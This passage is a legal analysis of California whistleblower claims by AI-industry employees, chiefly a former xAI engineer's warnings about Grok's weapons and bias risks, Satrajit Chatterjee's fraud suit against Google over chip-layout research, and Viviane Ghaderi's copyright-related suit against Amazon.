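xAI could also cite *Livingston v. Wyeth* (2008), a federal appeals decision under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Mark Livingston, a training manager at the drug maker Wyeth, warned that the company would miss a deadline for training its staff and might cover this up. The court ruled against him, partly because he was speculating about what Wyeth might do. xAI would add that deciding how much to spend on safety is a discretionary decision of the kind that the California Supreme Court, in *Kolla's*, said section 1102.5 doesn't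 cover.

Kim's lawyers can reply that the test is what he reasonably believed, and that xAI's reading would defeat the purpose of the law. Suppose an employee learns that her company will dump chemicals in a river tomorrow. Under xAI's reading, the law protects her only if she waits until the river is polluted before telling her manager. In *Kolla's*, the court rejected a narrow reading of "disclose" partly because it would have discouraged useful reports.

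They can also cite *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), in which the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects a report of a violation that hasn't happened yet if the employee reasonably believes it is likely. Sarbanes-Oxley is written in the present tense too, covering conduct the employee reasonably believes "constitutes a violation". The California Supreme Court drew on decisions about that Act in *Lawson*, so it might do so again. Neither *Livingston* nor *Sylvester* binds a California court, and no published California decision appears to have settled the question.

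Subdivision (b) is probably best read as protecting a warning about a particular violation if the employee knows facts showing that the company is about to commit it. This would cover the employee who knows about the chemicals. It wouldn't cover a warning that a careless company is bound to break some law eventually, because an employee could say that about almost any careless company.

"Virtually guaranteed" sounds more like the second kind of warning. The phrase is also his lawyers', and the complaint doesn't quote any message in which Kim told xAI that it would break the law. That doesn't defeat his claim, since he didn't have to name a law when he complained to xAI, but he will need to show what he believed at the time and why.

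### The weapons warnings

Kim relies on a federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p)(2)(B), that makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction knowing that the person intends to use the information for a violent federal crime. He describes the danger as Grok giving such information to users whose violent plans xAI "knew or had reason to know" about. The statute requires actual knowledge, so having reason to know isn't enough.

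A violation would therefore require a user with violent plans, an answer from Grok that helped with them, and someone at xAI who knew about them. Kim says he was increasingly concerned that Grok could give such help, but he doesn't describe a test or real conversation in which it did.

*Contreras*, the case of the worker who misread the Equal Pay Act, partly helps Kim, because an engineer can reasonably misunderstand how much knowledge a criminal statute requires. But he still needed grounds to think that xAI was breaking the law or about to break it. His claim would be much stronger if he had shown Ba a transcript in which Grok gave bomb-making instructions to someone who had just announced an attack.

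### The bias report

Kim's warnings about bias depend less on prediction, because he says he confirmed between July and September 2025 that the latest version of Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups. He sent his written findings to the legal department, which suggests that he saw them as a legal matter.

It is hard to identify a law that this bias broke. Kim cites section 11549.63 of California's Government Code, under which nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. It is a policy statement in a 2024 law mainly about state agencies' use of AI, so xAI would argue that a private company can't violate it. The section may be more useful for his public-policy tort claim, though xAI would object, as Ralee did about the aircraft regulations, that the law was aimed at someone else.

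Kim doesn't cite an obvious candidate, California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars businesses from discriminating against customers by race. The Act may not fit his concern, because a claim under it generally requires intentional discrimination, and bias in what Grok writes about racial groups isn't the same as treating its users differently. If Kim's concern was that employers might use Grok to screen applicants, he was again predicting a violation, this time by xAI's customers.

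Kim has a better argument under consumer-protection law. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids companies from advertising qualities their products lack. Kim says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. If it was, the violation had already begun when he wrote his report.

But he doesn't identify a particular advertisement or say that he told anyone at xAI that customers were being misled. His lawyers could argue that xAI knew what it told customers, so a report that Grok was biased was enough to show that its marketing was false. That argument would be stronger if they found a specific promise, because a court might consider xAI's description of its AI as "truth-seeking" too vague to be false.

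### Other evidence Kim could use

The November 2026 suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other advocacy groups also names SpaceX's AI companies. If a court accepts the groups' theory that unsafe AI development is itself an unfair practice, Kim could argue that he was reporting a continuing violation and didn't need to predict one. But the groups sued fourteen months after Kim lost his job, and the first incidents they describe involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, not Grok.

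Kim's lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because Grok later generated sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a global uproar over the images. The images support his claim that Grok lacked safeguards, but the specific dangers he says he reported were bias and weapons. He complained about safety resources after xAI released its image generator in December 2024, though he doesn't say he warned about sexual images.

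Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European Union rules required, until Musk intervened. He doesn't say he reported this, and section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law. He could still use the episode as evidence of how Ba treated safety rules.

### How SB 53 would have changed the claim

SB 53 can't help Kim because Ba fired him on September 15, 2025, two weeks before Governor Newsom signed the bill and more than three months before its whistleblower provisions took effect. California courts presume that a new law doesn't apply to earlier events unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

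If Ba had fired Kim a year later, SB 53 would have suited his weapons warnings much better than section 1102.5 does. LawAI listed xAI as a frontier developer in January 2026, and by July 2025 Kim was collecting data on catastrophic risks for the safety team, so he would probably have been a covered employee. He would have needed evidence that Grok could give expert-level help with a weapon and that the casualties could reach the Act's threshold, but he wouldn't have needed to predict a crime. SB 53 would not have helped with the bias report.

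### The same facts in New York

Kim lived in Mountain View and worked in Palo Alto, so he has no good argument for using New York's section 740. If he had done the same job in New York, he could have claimed protection for his weapons warnings under the section's danger ground without identifying any crime.

Grok was already available to the public, so Kim wouldn't have the problem of an employee who warns about an unreleased model. He could compare his case to *Lawlor*, in which the employer's practice gave a known hazard a way to spread. xAI was offering Grok to anyone while, by Kim's account, Ba resisted safeguards that might have stopped Grok from helping someone make a weapon.

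xAI would cite *Cueto* and call the danger speculative. That is a serious objection unless Kim has test results he hasn't described. A judge would want to know what Grok could actually tell someone about making anthrax, and whether that went beyond what a library book could. The bias report probably wouldn't qualify as a warning of danger to health or safety, so he would need to show a reasonable belief that the bias broke a law.

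Ba's possible embarrassment could also hurt Kim more in New York. If the judge required but-for cause and the jury thought Ba would have fired Kim anyway for making him look bad in front of Musk, Kim would lose.

Menin has introduced a New York City bill, Introduction 2605, that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law. The payment would reward them for information rather than compensate them for being fired.

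### The docket to December 2026

As of December 2026, no ruling, trial date or settlement had been reported in the case (No. 26CV495445). No demurrer (a motion to dismiss a claim as legally inadequate), removal to federal court or motion to compel arbitration had been reported either, though the court's register may list one.

When Joel Soileau, a former employee without a lawyer, sued SpaceX in state court, the company moved the case to federal court and won an order sending it to arbitration (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Remand; and Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration*, 2024). Kim's case should be harder to move to federal court, because he is a Californian and alleges that xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto. He cites a federal explosives law as one of the laws he thought xAI might break, but that shouldn't make his state-law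 claims federal.

Arbitration is a bigger risk. Kim has asked for a jury, but he doesn't say whether his employment agreement contains an arbitration clause. The recent Ninth Circuit ruling for eight fired SpaceX workers, which Law360 reported, wouldn't help him avoid it because he doesn't allege sexual harassment. If there is a clause, xAI could lose the right to enforce it by litigating first, even if the delay doesn't harm Kim, under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024).

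xAI has an obvious target for a demurrer in Kim's separate claim under the Unfair Competition Law. He asks for punitive damages under it, but that law generally limits private plaintiffs to injunctions and the return of money or property. A demurrer to the section 1102.5 claim is less promising. In California, a demurrer can't remove just part of a claim, so if the bias report is enough to support the claim, the judge can let all of it proceed without deciding whether the weapons warnings count. In that event, the question of predicted violations would probably have to wait until summary judgment or the instructions to the jury.

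## Earlier suits over AI work at Google and Amazon

Satrajit Chatterjee's suit against Google, an older California case, has progressed further than the suits against Figure and xAI. He sued in Santa Clara County in May 2022 (No. 22CV398683), alleging that Google fired him for objecting to false claims about an AI system that designs computer chips. A judge refused to dismiss his whistleblower claim. Viviane Ghaderi sued Amazon in Los Angeles County in 2024, partly over copyright in its language-model work, but there is no known ruling in her case.

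### What Chatterjee reported

Chatterjee managed engineers in Google's research division. Chatterjee (2023) says in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* that part of his job was to judge whether a project called Morpheus had commercial potential. Morpheus used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to decide where to place a chip's large components. In April 2020, Google researchers claimed in a paper that the method could produce "superhuman or comparable" layouts in under six hours.

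Chatterjee's team ran its own tests that summer and found that commercial tools were competitive. He also thought the Morpheus team's comparison was unfair because, by his account, it adjusted its own method for each chip but ran the rival tools on their default settings. More than a third of one rival tool's runs failed to finish, and the Morpheus team counted them as losses.

Google was discussing a cloud-computing contract with a chip-software firm that Chatterjee calls "Company S". He valued the contract at $120 million a year and feared Company S would sign because it wrongly thought Google had a revolutionary technology. In October 2020, he told his manager and two other senior colleagues that Google "could be charged with fraud" if it kept claiming its method was superior. In November, he sent a critical memo to six senior people, and in the emails that followed, he wrote of "potential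 fraud with a 3rd party".

In April 2021, Google gave Chatterjee a written warning, partly for "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". It lowered his performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion that year. In June, the journal *Nature* published a version of the paper, and Chatterjee emailed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about it. He and several colleagues then wrote a paper disputing the results.

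On March 23, 2022, a Google committee refused to let them publish it. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google fired him. His complaint dates the firing to May 23, which must be a mistake because he sued on May 6. The judge gave the date as March 23.

The amended complaint has two claims, one under section 1102.5 and one for the public-policy tort. The predicate laws Chatterjee cites are state and federal statutes on securities fraud, mail and wire fraud, theft by false pretences and conspiracy. He also argues that the written warning amounted to a rule against reporting fraud, which section 1102.5(a) forbids.

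### Why the judge let the claim proceed

Google asked the court to dismiss both claims. It argued that Chatterjee's reports were an internal personnel matter, no more than "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips", as quoted in The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023).

Judge Frederick Chung rejected this argument in a tentative ruling in July 2023. He wrote that Google was assuming that internal personnel matters and reports of unlawful conduct are "always mutually exclusive". He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in breaking the law. Google had won dismissal of other claims earlier in the case, according to the Star.

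Chung issued his ruling on August 4. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) quotes parts of it, including Chung's remark that messages from Google's Employee Relations department "further corroborate" that Chatterjee had engaged in allegedly protected activity. Chung also refused to strike the allegation that Google had left the contrary data out of the *Nature* paper.

The ruling is useful to AI safety staff because most of their warnings are also technical disagreements. An evaluator who reports that a test was too weak to support the company's public claims is disagreeing with other researchers about method. Under Chung's reasoning, she can still be reporting a violation. But Chung decided only whether the case could continue, and his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

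The case's current status is unclear. No later ruling, trial or settlement is known, and the two sides may have settled privately. If the case is still open, California's five-year period for bringing it to trial will end in May 2027, unless something has paused that period.

### Was Chatterjee's belief reasonable?

Most employers deny that a report had anything to do with the firing. According to Chatterjee, Google admitted in a sworn declaration that it disciplined and later fired him for raising fraud concerns that it considered baseless. If so, he has little left to prove about causation, and the main question would be whether he had reasonable cause to believe his accusations. If he did, Google could hardly cite them as an independent reason for firing him.

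The strongest evidence against Chatterjee is an alleged admission. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) quotes a sworn declaration by Courtney Laster, who investigated his conduct for Google. According to Laster, he suspected fraud but said he "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee denies saying this. If a jury believes Laster, his section 1102.5 claim will probably fail, because suspicion without evidence isn't reasonable cause.

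In reply, Chatterjee can cite Eli Collins, a Google vice president who defended him in the November 2020 emails as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to an important partner. Collins also wrote that he saw excited researchers who perhaps hyped their early results, not cheating, so his email supports the worry about overselling more than the word "fraud". Five months later, Collins gave Chatterjee the written warning. Chatterjee also says that a member of the Morpheus team repeated his team's later experiments and got consistent results.

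The scientific dispute continued after the firing. Markov reports that researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that older methods and commercial software outperformed Google's code. Goldie and colleagues respond that the San Diego team skipped pre-training, in which the system first practises on other chips, and used far less computing power than the original study. They add that *Nature* reviewed the paper again and concluded in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov writes in a later article, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, that the addendum *Nature* published that September left the major concerns unanswered.

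Both sides have an interest in the answer. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean wrote the *Nature* paper. Markov helped write the paper that Google refused to publish, and he works for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

Chatterjee needed a reasonable belief when he made his reports, so a jury wouldn't have to decide who was right about the chips. *Nature* reached its conclusion two years after he lost his job. It was also considering a different question, since a company could mislead a customer about how its method compares with the customer's own product even if the paper on that method is sound enough to stand.

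Chatterjee's concern about Company S is the strongest of his three theories of fraud. The second is that exaggerated research could inflate Alphabet's share price, but one paper on chip layout may be too minor to matter to investors in a company that large. The third is that Google broke promises it made to shareholders in its published AI principles, including one to uphold "high standards of scientific excellence". Google would answer that a company's principles aren't law and that such a promise is too vague to count as a false statement.

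Google could argue that even Chatterjee's theory about Company S describes a fraud that never happened. In November 2020, he wrote that the fraud would very likely "have gone through" if his team hadn't been there to prevent it, and he later told Pichai that he and his manager had shared the gist of their findings with the firm. Chatterjee has a good reply, because the federal fraud statutes punish a scheme to defraud even if nobody loses money. Kim, who cites a law on teaching people to make weapons, has no equally simple answer to xAI's argument that he was only predicting a violation.

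Google could also argue that it objected to how Chatterjee behaved. In its written warning, Google accused him of an "unprofessional tone" and of calling Morpheus a "train wreck" and a "tire fire". Google would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for this alone. That would be difficult because he denies using those words and says the investigators never asked him about them. Cynthia Vatalaro lost to Sacramento County largely because her rudest remarks were in emails she didn't dispute. Chatterjee also says Google didn't discipline two senior colleagues who had criticised him harshly in the November emails.

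### Ghaderi v. Amazon

Ghaderi, an AI researcher with a doctorate, filed her suit on April 16, 2024 (No. 24STCV09529), according to Lexis Legal News. She is suing Amazon.com Services and two of its managers. Top Class Actions' *ex amazon employee alleges company violated multiple laws in developing ai* reports that she last worked for the company from March 2022 to November 2023.

When Ghaderi returned from maternity leave, she took over a project on large language models. Her duties included flagging breaches of Amazon's internal copyright policies and reporting them to its lawyers. According to *Alexa Copyright Violations*, a blog post that quotes The Register's report on the suit, she says that in March 2023 her director, Andrey Styskin, asked her to find out why Amazon was missing its search quality goals for Alexa, its voice assistant. She says she met someone from the legal department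 and explained that upper management had told her to go against the lawyers' directions.

She says her boss told her to ignore legal advice that limited the material the model could use, according to Business Insider. When she objected, she was allegedly told that "everyone else is doing it" (Complete Music Update, 2024).

Most of the lawsuit is about her leave. According to HR Grapevine (2024), she says that her performance reviews ignored her work from before the leave, and that Styskin demoted her and took away her team. She complained to human resources that this was discrimination and retaliation over her pregnancy, and that Amazon was setting her impossible tasks. The department didn't uphold her complaints, and Amazon later fired her.

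Notebookcheck's *Amazon AI team flouted copyright laws to win arms race* describes her claims as discrimination, retaliation, harassment and wrongful termination. Press reports don't list the statutes behind these claims, so it isn't clear whether she relies on section 1102.5 for the copyright warnings. Amazon is not known to have responded in detail to the copyright allegation. The court scheduled a case management conference for August 14, 2024, but the suit's current status is unclear.

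If she does rely on section 1102.5, the difference between policy and law will matter, because a report that managers were ignoring an internal copyright policy isn't enough by itself. Notebookcheck reports her allegation that she also told Amazon's legal department, which was best placed to investigate, that her leaders had directed her to violate "applicable law." That would include the federal Copyright Act.

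In 2023, the law was unsettled on whether a company could train a model on copyrighted works without permission. Amazon might argue that the copying was fair use, an exception in copyright law. That defense would be weak against a claim based on her report, because she needed only a reasonable belief that the copying was illegal, and Amazon's own lawyers had apparently urged caution. It would be stronger against a claim that Amazon punished her for refusing to copy the material, because the test for refusals is stricter. She may also have trouble proving what the lawyers advised, because a company can normally keep its legal advice out of court.

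Amazon may not have fired her because of the copyright warnings. About eight months passed between the March meeting and her firing, and she complained about pregnancy discrimination after giving the warnings. A jury could find that Amazon punished her for both the warnings and the complaints, or only for taking leave. If she wins on the leave alone, the court might never have to decide whether a copyright warning about an AI model is a protected report.

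### A ruling on the Project Nimbus protests

One other AI-related employment suit in California has produced a ruling. In *Anderson v. Google*, former employees sued after Google fired them over protests against its cloud-computing and AI work for the Israeli military. Google and Amazon had signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, in 2021. HR Dive reports that the protesters entered Google's premises, where security confronted them and police arrested them.

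Judge Beth Labson Freeman let the former employees proceed with their claims under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, but dismissed some of the claims they had brought under the laws of California, New York and Washington.

The decision does little to help employees who warn that an AI system is dangerous. Title VII protects employees from discrimination based on characteristics such as religion and national origin, and from retaliation for opposing it. An engineer who objected to the same contract only because she thought the software might misidentify targets would have no Title VII claim.

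### Why fraud and copyright are easier to cite than danger

Chatterjee was worried about a customer and investors losing money, and Ghaderi was worried about the rights of authors and publishers. Neither warned that anyone would get hurt, but their warnings are easier to protect legally than many warnings about deaths, because laws against fraud and copyright infringement already apply to AI companies.

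A company can also commit fraud before a customer signs anything, and it can infringe copyright by copying books to train a model it never releases. An employee who reports either violation can describe something that has already happened. A researcher who thinks an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon usually can't, so she may have to argue that section 1102.5 covers predictions.

Suppose Chatterjee had found that the AI-designed chips performed as advertised but might overheat in medical devices. The possible harm would have been much worse than that from a bad cloud contract, yet he would have needed to find a product-safety rule that covered the chips and explain how Google was breaking it. If Google had also told the device makers that the chips were safe, he could again have alleged fraud.

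Alleging fraud is risky, however, because it means accusing particular colleagues of dishonesty. A researcher can call a model dangerous without doing that. Google treated Chatterjee's accusation as misconduct in itself. An employee in his position would do better to set out what the company told the customer, what the tests found and why the employee thinks the difference is illegal, without discussing colleagues' motives.
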